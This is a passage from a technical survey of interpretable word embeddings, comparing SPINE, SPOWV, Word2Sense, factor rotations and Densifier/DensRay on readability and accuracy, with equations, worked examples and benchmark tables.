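The average sparsity loss acts on each hidden unit $h$. If $\rho_h$ is the unit's average value over the whole vocabulary and $\rho^*$ is a target, the loss is

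$$\text{ASL} = \sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - \rho^*)^2$$

Subramanian and colleagues set the target at 0.15. A unit with a lower average costs nothing.

A low average doesn't guarantee any zeros. Suppose the target is 0.5 and the vocabulary has four words. A unit with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 meets the target and sorts the words into two groups. A unit with the value 0.5 for all four words meets it equally well, yet it is active for every word and cannot tell any of them apart. The partial sparsity loss penalises units like that. For $V$ words it is

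$$\text{PSL} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\sum_h z_{ih}(1 - z_{ih})$$

where $z_{ih}$ is the value of unit $h$ for word $i$. The product $z(1-z)$ is 0 when $z$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $z$ is 0.5. The unit that sorts the words adds nothing to the loss, and the flat unit adds 0.25. Including this term made the GloVe-based vectors 22% sparser and the Word2Vec-based ones 67% sparser at comparable reconstruction errors.

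Subramanian and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty in place of both terms, but to get equally coherent dimensions they had to make the penalty so heavy that the network reconstructed the original vectors badly. One weakness of L1 is that it measures only the total of the values. For example, if each word has a two-dimensional vector with a single 1, the L1 penalty is the same whether all the words have the 1 in the second dimension or half have it in each. The first arrangement carries no information. The average sparsity loss distinguishes the two, since with a target of 0.15 it is 0.72 for the first arrangement and 0.25 for the second.

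### The trade-off that appeared during tuning

Subramanian and colleagues compared settings using an automatic measure of coherence from topic-model research, which tends to match human judgments. High coherence came with high reconstruction error, and vectors with high reconstruction error did poorly on the downstream tasks. The researchers therefore set a maximum error and chose the most coherent setting below it.

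This is unusually direct evidence that making dimensions more readable can reduce accuracy, because the same method applied to the same original vectors produced versions that were more readable and less useful. Accuracy probably falls because pushing values up to 1 erases differences between words. Suppose *Paris* has the value 0.9 on a dimension for places and *village* has 0.6. Raising both to 1 gives a tidier list of places, but the dimension no longer distinguishes the two words. If no other dimension records that difference, the network cannot rebuild it and a classifier cannot use it.

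The number of hidden units involved the same trade-off. Using 1,000 units was a compromise, because the dimensions were less coherent with 500, while with 2,000 or more they were more coherent and easier to interpret but performance on the downstream tasks dropped severely. The drop is a little surprising, since Faruqui and colleagues got their best GloVe results with 3,000 dimensions per word, and it probably comes from how SPINE uses the extra units.

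With as many units as words, the result would be one-hot vectors, which Subramanian and colleagues use as their extreme case of vectors that are readable but significantly worse on downstream tasks. They did not test this limit, and one-hot vectors would fail the word intrusion test. Only one word has a nonzero value on each dimension, so the other three "top" words would be arbitrary and people could only guess the intruder. A one-hot dimension is easy to name because it stands for a single word, but dimensions score well on the intrusion test by grouping several related words.

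Subramanian and colleagues describe the drawbacks of high coherence and extra units in words but give no accuracy figures for the settings they rejected, so readers cannot calculate how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in interpretability. The published scores come from one setting, chosen partly to keep reconstruction error low. The small losses in those scores show that a good compromise exists, but losses at other settings could be much larger.

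### How readable SPINE's dimensions are

For the intrusion test, Subramanian and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the 1,000 dimensions in each set of sparse vectors. They also made SPOWV vectors with 1,000 dimensions so that the sets were comparable. Scores are the percentage of intruders found, and random guessing would score 20%.

| Source vectors | Original | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
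| Word2Vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

All three workers chose the same word on nearly half of the SPINE questions, compared with 18% to 28% for the other vectors. The SPOWV scores are far below the 71% in Faruqui and colleagues' own test, which used longer codes and only the dimensions with the highest variance.

Different dimensions often correspond to different senses of a word. For *remote*, one of the strongest dimensions in the Word2Vec-based vectors has the top words *villages, hamlet, villagers, village, huts*, and another has *button, buttons, click, password, keyboard*. In the original Word2Vec vectors, a strong dimension for the same word has the top words *microsoft, sr, malaysia, jan, cruisers*.

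These tests covered only 15,000 frequent words. Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, trained SPINE on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. They left out most names of people and places, and showed 19 master's students three top words from a dimension and an intruder. The students confidently picked the intruder in 36% of the questions, or 56% if we include cases where they hesitated between it and another word. Guessing among four words would give 25%. The option to hesitate explains some of the gap from the original 75%, but the larger vocabulary probably matters too, because rare words can rank among the top words of a dimension.

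### What happened to accuracy

Subramanian and colleagues compared the vectors on seven tasks. Similarity scores are Spearman correlations on WordSim-353, multiplied by 100, and scores on the other tasks are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | GloVe | SPOWV from GloVe | SPINE from GloVe | Word2Vec | SPOWV from Word2Vec | SPINE from Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
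| Question type | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
| Sports news | 95.47 | 95.60 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 79.35 | 81.72 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
| Computer news | 71.68 | 77.86 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
| Noun phrase bracketing | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |

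Starting from GloVe, SPINE raised accuracy on all six classification tasks, from an average of 79.0% to 82.1%. Starting from Word2Vec, accuracy rose on three tasks and fell on three, and the average rose only from 81.4% to 81.9%. Accuracy on bracketing rose by 1.7 points with GloVe and fell by 2.7 with Word2Vec. The bracketing test set has about 2,000 phrases, so the loss is probably real, but the gain could be due to chance.

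SPINE lost 2.1 points on word similarity with GloVe and 5.6 with Word2Vec. This test has no classifier that could benefit from the extra dimensions, so the scores reflect only how much the transformation distorted the angles between word vectors. SPINE reconstructs the original vectors with some error, so some loss is expected.

Subramanian and colleagues' comparison of SPINE with SPOWV gives little support to their claim that readability explains the accuracy gains. Both methods produce sparse vectors with 1,000 dimensions, and SPINE's are far more readable. With GloVe, SPINE is one point more accurate on average across the six classification tasks. With Word2Vec, SPOWV is 1.4 points more accurate, even though people picked out the intruder words in its dimensions only 42% of the time.

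The idea is more plausible for random forests than for some other classifiers, because a random forest splits the data on one dimension at a time, so the direction of the axes affects what it can learn. Subramanian and colleagues tried random forests and two other kinds of classifier, but they didn't publish separate scores for each kind.

### A retest on medical text

In *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison between SPINE and SPOWV on medical language. They trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on more than 6 billion words of medical research papers, then converted the vectors of the 20,000 most frequent words into sparse 1,000-dimensional vectors.

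Finding enough judges with medical knowledge was impractical, so the researchers measured readability with 93 categories from a medical dictionary. For each dimension, they checked what share of each category's words were among the words with the highest or lowest values, and kept the share for the best-matching category. With GloVe, the average over all dimensions was 8.6% for the original vectors, 9.9% for SPOWV and 18.1% for SPINE. With skip-gram, the corresponding averages were 9.6%, 12.3% and 16.7%.

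Two of the three tasks classified 3,792 sentences from patients' forum posts, one as positive, negative or neutral and the other as fact, opinion or experience. The third assigned each of about 2,000 patients' questions to one of nine digestive conditions. Average accuracy was 70.5% with the original GloVe vectors, 71.4% after applying SPOWV and 70.7% after applying SPINE. With skip-gram, the corresponding figures were 70.8%, 71.7% and 70.4%. These differences are about as small as chance would produce, so neither method appears to have changed accuracy much.

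Scores on word similarity tests fell again with SPINE, sometimes by a lot. On a list of medical word pairs rated for similarity, the correlation for skip-gram fell from 0.56 to 0.44 with SPINE but rose to 0.60 with SPOWV. The correlation for GloVe on the same list fell only from 0.56 to 0.53 with SPINE.

### Word2Sense: senses from a topic model

SPINE and SPOWV both need existing word vectors as input. Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya (2019), in *Word2Sense*, instead built readable vectors directly from text using a standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). To apply LDA to single words, they gathered everything that occurs near a given word and treated it as one document.

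In this model, a sense $z$ is a probability distribution $\beta_z$ over the vocabulary, and each word $w$ has a distribution $\theta_w$ over senses. To produce a neighbour of $w$, the model first draws a sense from $\theta_w$ and then draws a word from that sense. The probability that $c$ appears near $w$ is therefore

$$p(c \mid w) = \sum_z \theta_w[z]\,\beta_z[c]$$

For example, suppose *cell* belongs 70% to a sense about biology and 30% to one about prisons. If *membrane* has a probability of 0.02 in the biology sense and 0 in the prison sense, its probability near *cell* is 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.014. Fitting the model means finding the distributions that best explain the counts in the corpus. The corpus held 3.5 billion words of web pages and Wikipedia, and fitting took five hours on a single multicore processor.

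Turning the fitted model into word vectors takes a few more steps:

1. For each word, add two estimates of its senses, one from the words around it and one from its own appearances near other words.
2. Merge senses that are nearly the same. This reduced 3,000 senses to 2,250. Without it, two similar words could fall into different copies of one sense and look less alike than they are.
3. Multiply each value by how common the sense is in the corpus.
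4. Keep the 75 largest values, set the rest to zero, and rescale so that they add up to 1.

In the topic model's vectors, a word has at most 75 nonzero values, compared with roughly 150 in SPINE. The three strongest senses of *tie* concern knots, clothing and football results. For *bat* they are the animal, tobacco and cricket. The tobacco sense probably comes from the company British American Tobacco, abbreviated BAT.

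Panigrahi and colleagues trained their own skip-gram vectors for comparison, with 500 dimensions, the best size they tried. The scores below are Spearman correlations with human ratings. Word2Sense compares words by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of cosine similarity. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

| Word list | Word2Sense | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, all pairs | 0.723 | 0.732 |
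| WordSim-353, similarity pairs | 0.747 | 0.769 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness pairs | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.388 | 0.393 |
| MT-771 | 0.685 | 0.688 |
| MEN | 0.772 | 0.780 |
| RG | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| MC | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| RW (rare words) | 0.374 | 0.365 |

Word2Sense scores lower than Word2Vec on seven of the nine lists, but the average difference is only 0.01. Interpretable vectors can therefore come close to Word2Vec even on the kind of test where SPINE did worst.

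Limiting each word to 75 values lowered average precision from 0.791 to 0.751 in a test of entailment, meaning that every instance of one word is also an instance of another (every dog is an animal).

For text classification and bracketing, Panigrahi and colleagues also made SPOWV and SPINE vectors from Word2Vec, using the settings recommended in the original papers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

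| Task | Word2Sense | Word2Vec | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news | 86.5 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 81.0 |
| Computer news | 86.1 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Religion news | 96.5 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| Noun phrase bracketing | 69.3 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Sentiment | 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Question type | 97.0 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 94.0 |

The labels for sports and religion news may be swapped, since Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues both found baseball and hockey much easier to tell apart than the religion pair. Either way, Word2Sense matched or beat Word2Vec on five of the six tasks, though its gains on bracketing, sentiment and question type are under one point.

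SPINE did worse than Word2Vec on every task except computer news, including losses of 3.4 points on sentiment and 2.9 on question type. In the original study, it gained 4 points on question type. The borrowed settings are one possible cause. Subramanian and colleagues chose them to keep the reconstruction error under a ceiling for their own Word2Vec vectors, and the same settings may have produced a larger error on vectors from another corpus.

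In an intrusion test, 30 judges found 75.3% of the intruders in Word2Sense. Panigrahi and colleagues compare this with 74.8% for SPINE, but they copied that figure from the SPINE paper, so the two results come from different judges.

### The same judges for every method

In *Plongements Interprétables pour la Détection de Biais Cachés*, Bourgeade, Muller and Van de Cruys (2021) tested several sets of interpretable vectors. All three served as judges for every set, without knowing which set each question came from. They used the GloVe-based SPINE and SPOWV vectors that Subramanian and colleagues had released, the older NNSE vectors, and NMF300, a simple set they made by factoring a matrix of Wikipedia co-occurrence counts into two non-negative matrices.

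Bourgeade and colleagues also made the intruders harder to spot by drawing them from related dimensions. For the SPINE dimension with the top words *pius, pope, diocese, bishops*, the intruder would normally be a word such as *baseline* or *sculptures*. With their method, it could be *judaism* or *preacher*.

The accuracy figures below are simple averages of the scores the researchers published for eight tasks, including sentiment, sarcasm and yes-or-no questions. The dense baseline is fastText. The researchers tried a small sample of its dimensions and did no better than guessing.

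| Vectors | Numbers per word | Intruders found | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 300 | about chance | 63.6% |
| NMF300 | 300 | 76% | 55.7% |
| NNSE | 300 | 79% | 60.1% |
| SPOWV | 1,000 | 38% | 64.9% |
| SPINE | 1,000 | 79% | 63.7% |
| Word2Sense | 2,250 | 65% | 63.8% |

In these results, accuracy follows vector length more closely than readability. SPOWV is the least readable of the sparse sets but the most accurate, and NNSE and SPINE are equally readable but differ by 3.6 points in accuracy. The three sets with longer vectors match or slightly beat fastText, while the two readable sets with only 300 numbers per vector fall well short of it. The sets were trained on different corpora with different methods, so the link with length is only suggestive. Each intrusion score is also based on just 50 dimensions, which makes the gap between SPINE and Word2Sense less certain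 than it looks.

SPINE beat fastText on four of the eight tasks, and all four require comparing two texts, such as a question and a Wikipedia passage. For these tasks, the classifier received the two averaged vectors $u$ and $v$, along with their differences $|u - v|$ and products $uv$ in each dimension. Rotating the axes changes those differences and products, so readable axes could help even a linear classifier here. But the evidence is mixed, because SPINE did slightly worse than fastText on two other tasks with paired texts, sarcasm and humour.

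The experiment also illustrates a use for readable dimensions. Bourgeade and colleagues looked at which dimensions carried the largest weights to find accidental patterns in datasets. On the yes-or-no questions with SPINE vectors, the strongest dimension for "no" had the top words *leaked, confidential, libby, fbi*. Questions about secrets and intelligence agencies may have the answer "no" more often in that dataset, and a classifier could use this pattern without reading the passage.

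### Using words themselves as dimensions

Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, removed the need to guess a dimension's name. Their method rebuilds each word's vector from the vectors of other words:

$$x_i \approx \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad 0 \le c_{ij} \le 1$$

The weights $c_{ij}$ form the new vector of word $i$, so the vector has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. Without the rule $j \neq i$, the best way to rebuild *dog* would be to use *dog* itself. Xia and Zhu adapted SPINE's capped function and sparsity losses to keep most weights at zero. In the resulting vectors, 95% of the weights were zero for GloVe and 99% for Word2Vec.

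Compared with the original vectors, accuracy on computer news rose by 9.1 points with GloVe and 10.5 with Word2Vec, and accuracy on question type rose by 7.5 points with GloVe and 4.5 with Word2Vec. Accuracy on bracketing fell from 73.3% to 68.7% with GloVe and from 77.9% to 70.7% with Word2Vec. When the distance ratio was calculated with ordinary distances instead of cosines, the new vectors did slightly better than SPINE, at 1.27 against 1.25 for GloVe and 1.34 against 1.28 for Word2Vec.

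Xia and Zhu also reran the older methods. On bracketing, SPOWV lost 3.4 points with GloVe and 7.6 with Word2Vec, while SPINE gained 0.3 with GloVe and lost 5.4 with Word2Vec. Sparse vectors thus hurt bracketing more than the text tasks, at least when the source is Word2Vec, possibly because sorting news articles requires only a rough idea of the topic, whereas grouping the words of a phrase depends on finer distinctions that sparse vectors discard.

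They also criticized SPINE because its dimensions changed between training runs. When they trained it twice, the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%, so a label attached to a dimension after one run may not fit any dimension after the next. Using the words themselves as a fixed dictionary is meant to avoid this.

The overall geometry varies much less between training runs than the individual dimensions do. *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) trained Word2Vec and SPINE ten times each on two English corpora and tested them on three word-similarity lists. SPINE's correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.01 or less. On the larger corpus, its average correlation on WordSim-353 was 0.57, against 0.65 for Word2Vec, and it scored lower than Word2Vec in five of the six comparisons.

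Guillot and colleagues then kept only the largest values in each SPINE vector and set the rest to zero, to see whether a person could read a whole word vector rather than just a single dimension. The correlations held with as few as 50 values per word but fell with ten, which is roughly the number of properties people list when they describe a word.

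## Rotating the vectors without changing their distances

Sparse coding and SPINE both shift words relative to one another, which is why their word similarity scores move up or down. A rotation turns the axes without changing the distances between words. It also keeps the number of dimensions at 300, so a classifier has no extra weights to fit. If rotated vectors are easier to interpret and also score differently on some task, the change in score has to come from the axes.

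### Why similarity and analogy scores stay the same

Let $T$ be the matrix of an orthogonal transformation, so that $T^{\top}T = I$. For any two word vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$(Ta)\cdot(Tb) = a^{\top}T^{\top}T\,b = a \cdot b$$

$$\cos(Ta,Tb) = \frac{(Ta)\cdot(Tb)}{\lVert Ta\rVert\,\lVert Tb\rVert} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \cos(a,b)$$

The lengths in the second line stay the same because the first line also holds when $a$ and $b$ are the same vector.

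For example, one rotation turns $(3,4)$ into $(5,0)$ and $(4,3)$ into $(4.8,-1.4)$. The dot product is still 24, both lengths are still 5, and the cosine is still 0.96. But the first vector now lies entirely on one axis, a change that can make a dimension readable.

Analogy scores cannot move either. Rotating $v_b - v_a + v_c$ gives the same result as rotating the three vectors first and then combining them, so the nearest word is the same. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, adds that only orthogonal transformations leave the cosines alone. (Stretching the whole space evenly also does, but that changes nothing of interest.)

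### Which classifiers a rotation affects

In the text classification tasks, the classifier's input is the average of a text's word vectors. Rotating the word vectors rotates this average in the same way, so the rotation can affect accuracy only through how the classifier handles rotated inputs. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating the training examples and the test example together never changes the prediction.

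Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of its weights (an L2 penalty) is invariant, for the same reason as with rotated sparse codes. Most support vector machines are invariant too. One with the popular RBF kernel compares two texts $x$ and $z$ only through

$$K(x,z) = \exp\left(-\lVert x-z\rVert^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

and a rotation does not change the distance in the exponent. Ng also includes ordinary neural networks, as long as their random starting weights favour no direction.

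An L1 penalty breaks the invariance because it adds up the weights' absolute values. The weights $(3,4)$ have a penalty of 7, but the rotation above turns them into $(5,0)$, which has a penalty of 5. Decision trees and random forests, which are collections of trees, also break it because each split compares a single dimension with a threshold. If a review is favourable whenever its first number exceeds its second, a tree has to approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns the boundary with one axis, so a single split is enough.

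Rotation can have a large effect on accuracy. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that tree-based methods usually beat neural networks on tables of numbers, but that randomly rotating the columns reversed the ranking. The rotation mixed together columns that each had a meaning, such as age or weight. The original axes of word vectors are arbitrary, so rotating them loses little information and might help.

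Ng proved that the right axes can greatly reduce the number of training examples a classifier needs. If only one input dimension is relevant, a rotationally invariant method may need a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant dimensions. With an L1 penalty, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant dimensions. In a simulation with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 dimensions, one of them relevant, the L1 classifier's error stayed low, while the L2 classifier's rose towards 50%. Subramanian and colleagues' argument that readable dimensions make good features could therefore be right, but only if the task depends on a few readable dimensions and the classifier can pick them out.

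### Factor rotation

Infinitely many rotations are possible, and most give axes as meaningless as the original ones. Park and colleagues chose one using factor rotation, a method psychologists use to interpret questionnaires. A factor analysis describes each question by its values on a few hidden factors. In one survey of engineering students, "Engineering fascinates me" had values of 0.669 and 0.627 on two factors, and a question about thinking up solutions to problems had 0.784 and −0.392. Both questions depend heavily on both factors, so neither factor is easy to name. After rotation, the fascination question had values of 0.158 and 0.906, and the problem-solving question had 0.861 and 0.157. The first factor now represents skill at solving problems, and the second represents interest in engineering.

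Park and colleagues treated words as the questions and dimensions as the factors. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on English Wikipedia and put the vectors into a matrix $A$ with $p = 306{,}491$ rows, one per word, and $m = 300$ columns. The rotated matrix is $\Lambda = AT$, with entries $\lambda_{ij}$. The program looks for the $T$ that minimises the Crawford–Ferguson criterion, which dates from 1970:

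$$f(\Lambda) = (1-\kappa)\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

The row term, on the left, is large when a word has large values on several dimensions. The column term, on the right, is large when many words have large values on the same dimension. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

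Lowering one term can raise the other. For the words $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, each term is 576. Rotating them to $(5,0)$ and $(4.8,-1.4)$ cuts the row term to about 90 but doubles the column term to 1,152, because both words now have large values on the same dimension. Without the column term, a rotation could give much of the vocabulary large values on one general dimension.

An orthogonal rotation doesn't change the length of a word's vector, so the sum of its squared values stays the same. Minimising the row term is therefore equivalent to maximising the sum of the fourth powers of all the values, which is higher when each word has a few large values rather than many middling ones.

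Park and colleagues tried four standard settings:

- Quartimax uses only the row term ($\kappa = 0$).
- Varimax sets $\kappa = 1/p$, about 0.000003 here. For orthogonal rotations, this maximises the variance of the squared values within each dimension.
- Parsimax sets $\kappa = (m-1)/(p+m-2)$. This comes to about 0.001, although the paper prints 0.0001.
- Factor parsimony uses only the column term ($\kappa = 1$).

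They ran each setting with orthogonal axes and again with oblique axes, which need not be at right angles. Oblique axes can pass through groups of words more easily, but they change the cosines between words. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have a cosine of 0.71. If one axis runs through each word, their coordinates become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.41)$, and the cosine drops to 0. Each word now has only one nonzero coordinate, but the cosine no longer reflects their similarity.

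### How readable the rotated dimensions are

Park and colleagues calculated the distance ratio, for which higher is better, for every rotation.

| Rotation | Skip-gram, orthogonal | Skip-gram, oblique | GloVe, orthogonal | GloVe, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 1.248 | 1.225 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 1.289 | 1.222 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 1.261 | 1.174 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.081 |

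The best rotation raised the ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 for skip-gram and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe. The comparison is fair at least for the orthogonal rotations, because they leave every distance between words unchanged. The ratio can then rise only because different words rank highest on each dimension.

Park and colleagues' comparison with SPOWV is much less convincing. SPOWV's ratios were 1.089 for skip-gram and 1.050 for GloVe, and its non-negative version did about as badly. These ratios are lower than those of the original vectors, yet human judges in two earlier studies found the intruder more often with SPOWV than with the originals. Distances in 3,000 sparse dimensions probably behave too differently for the ratios to be comparable. The figures therefore don't show that people would find rotated vectors easier to read than sparse ones.

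*Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025), a theoretical study with simulations, found quartimax more interpretable than varimax, the default in much statistical software. The choice seems to matter little for word vectors, since the two are equal for skip-gram and varimax is only slightly ahead for GloVe.

Rotated vectors have both a positive and a negative end on every dimension, unlike non-negative sparse vectors. Park and colleagues found that the two ends were about equally readable on average, but when one end was very readable, the other tended to be less readable. The readable end usually had the larger values. Reading only the end with the larger values on each dimension raised the ratio for orthogonal parsimax to 2.442.

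In some dimensions, the words at the top and bottom are ones that people use next to each other. One dimension has *depends, depend, rely* at the top and *on, upon, onto* at the bottom. Another has *years, month, weeks* at one end and *many, several, ago* at the other. These pairs aren't opposites in meaning, so a person who assumes that the bottom of a dimension is the reverse of the top will often be wrong.

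### What happened to accuracy

The scores for skip-gram are below. SimLex-999 is a Spearman correlation, and the rest are shares of correct answers.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | Analogy, meaning | Analogy, grammar | Sentiment | Question type | Sports news | Noun phrase bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.812 |
| SPOWV | 0.390 | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.910 | 0.955 | 0.836 |
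| Orthogonal: quartimax, varimax, factor parsimony | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.822 |
| Orthogonal: parsimax | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.819 |
| Oblique: quartimax, varimax | 0.422 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.820 |
| Oblique: parsimax | 0.421 | 0.671 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.826 |
| Oblique: factor parsimony | 0.417 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.751 | 0.928 | 0.952 | 0.820 |

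After orthogonal rotation, the similarity and analogy scores are the same to three decimals, as the proof implies. The changes in text classification are tiny, with about five more correct sentences in the sentiment test, one more correct question, and three fewer correct sports articles. Bracketing accuracy rises from 0.812 to between 0.819 and 0.822, or at most 22 more correct phrases out of 2,227. The standard error of each bracketing score is about 0.008, so even this gain could be due to chance.

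It's also doubtful that the rotation caused these changes. Park and colleagues trained both support vector machines and random forests but published one score per task. All four orthogonal rotations have exactly the same scores on the three text tasks. That would be an odd coincidence for random forests, since the axes differ, so the scores probably come from the support vector machine. But then the original vectors should have had the same scores too, so the small differences may come from rescaling or from how the researchers tuned the classifier.

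Oblique rotation did change the vectors' behaviour. The SimLex-999 correlation rose by 0.048, and accuracy on question type rose by 1.2 points, which is only six questions. Accuracy on grammar analogies fell by 2.8 points, or about 300 of 10,675 questions, which is too many to be chance. The results may be mixed because oblique coordinates shrink whatever the axes have in common and stretch the rest. This may remove some general relatedness that earns no credit on SimLex-999, while distorting the regular differences, such as *dance* to *dancing*, that grammar analogies depend on.

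Park and colleagues came close to tracing a trade-off curve in one experiment, where they varied $\kappa$ for the oblique skip-gram vectors and read each dimension at its stronger end. The distance ratio stayed near 2.0 up to $\kappa = 0.0001$ and then fell to 1.17 at $\kappa = 1$, while the SimLex-999 correlation stayed between 0.417 and 0.422. Large differences in readability had almost no effect on word similarity, even though oblique rotation can change it. They did not repeat the experiment for the classification tasks.

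### A total that rotation cannot change

Zobnin reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these gains. Let $W$ be a matrix with one word per row, each scaled to length 1. Zobnin measured the interpretability of dimension $k$ by

$$\text{interp}_k(W) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} W_{ik}\,W_{jk}\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

where the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The score is high when words with large values of the same sign on dimension $k$ are also similar overall.

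If $G = W^{\top}W$, this score is the $k$-th diagonal entry of $G^2$. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ turns $W$ into $WQ$ and $G^2$ into $Q^{\top}G^2Q$. The total over all dimensions is the trace, meaning the sum of the diagonal entries. Since the trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front,

$$\sum_k \text{interp}_k(WQ) = \text{tr}(Q^{\top}G^2Q) = \text{tr}(G^2QQ^{\top}) = \text{tr}(G^2) = \sum_k \text{interp}_k(W)$$

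By this measure, a rotation can make one dimension more interpretable only by making others less interpretable. Suppose two words are at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, so each dimension scores 1.92. Rotating the axes so that one runs midway between the words raises that axis's score to 3.84 and lowers the other's to 0.002, leaving the total unchanged.

Zobnin proposed concentrating as much of the score as possible in the first few dimensions. Singular value decomposition finds the axes that do this, which are the principal components. The first has the highest possible score, and each later one has the highest score available at right angles to all the earlier ones.

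The distance ratio can still rise because it uses only the top five words per dimension, while Zobnin's total includes all pairs of words. For example, if *apple, pear* and *plum* are at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and *hammer, saw* and *chisel* are at $(0.71, -0.71)$, all six tie on the first axis, so its top words mix fruit and tools. An orthogonal transformation can move the fruit to $(1,0)$ and the tools to $(0,1)$, which gives each axis a clear theme. Zobnin's score is 9 for each axis before and after the transformation. The sum of fourth powers doubles from 3 to 6, so quartimax would produce the readable axes.

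The total is conserved because of how Zobnin's formula is defined, and that formula misses much of what people mean by interpretable, since it gives the jumbled axis the same score as the fruit axis. For the experiments, Zobnin switched to a version that covers only the 50 highest-valued and 50 lowest-valued words on each dimension, and the trace argument does not apply to that version.

The example also suggests when factor rotation should work. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) argues that varimax makes factors easier to interpret because it in effect estimates real structure in the data. A rotation can line the axes up with groups of words that each lie along their own direction, but no set of axes would be better than any other if the words formed a perfectly round cloud. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which applies varimax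 to a model of images and text, first tests whether the vectors differ from such a cloud.

Principal components also have the advantage of hardly depending on the training run. Zobnin showed that if two runs give nearly the same cosines, their vectors differ by a nearly orthogonal transformation. Principal components depend on how the word vectors are arranged relative to one another rather than on the original axes, so they come out nearly the same in both runs. Zobnin trained fastText twice on the Russian Wikipedia with 100 dimensions. The leading components shared many more of their top and bottom words across the two runs than the original dimensions did. Later components were less stable because several had almost the same variance and could mix. In a range of Russian models, leading components picked out function words, surnames, foreign words and, in one case, fairy-tale characters.

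### Rotating towards a labelled property

Factor rotation leaves a person to work out what each axis means. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, instead chose the meaning in advance. Their method, Densifier, starts from a list of words with labels such as positive and negative. It looks for an axis $q$ of length 1 that keeps words with different labels far apart and words with the same label close together:

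$$\max_q\;\; \alpha_{\neq}\!\!\sum_{\text{different}} |q\cdot(e_v-e_w)| \;-\; \alpha_{=}\!\!\sum_{\text{same}} |q\cdot(e_v-e_w)|$$

Here $e_v$ and $e_w$ are the vectors of a pair of words, and the two $\alpha$ values are weights. Densifier improves a full rotation matrix in small steps. Each step leaves the matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so the program replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix before the next step.

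Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found that squaring the distances removes the need for gradual training. The quantity to maximise becomes $q^{\top}Aq$, where

$$A = \alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different}} d_{vw}d_{vw}^{\top} - \alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same}} d_{vw}d_{vw}^{\top}, \qquad d_{vw} = e_v - e_w$$

The best $q$ is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software can compute directly. This method is called DensRay. For example, if two positive words are at $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$ and two negative words are at $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, then $q = (0.71, -0.71)$. Both positive words have the value 0.71 on the new axis, and both negative words have −0.71.

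To test the axes, Dufter and Schütze ranked unseen words by sentiment or concreteness and compared the rankings with human labels. The average rank correlation over eight tests was 0.580 for Densifier and 0.581 for DensRay. An axis taken from a plain linear support vector machine scored higher, at 0.618.

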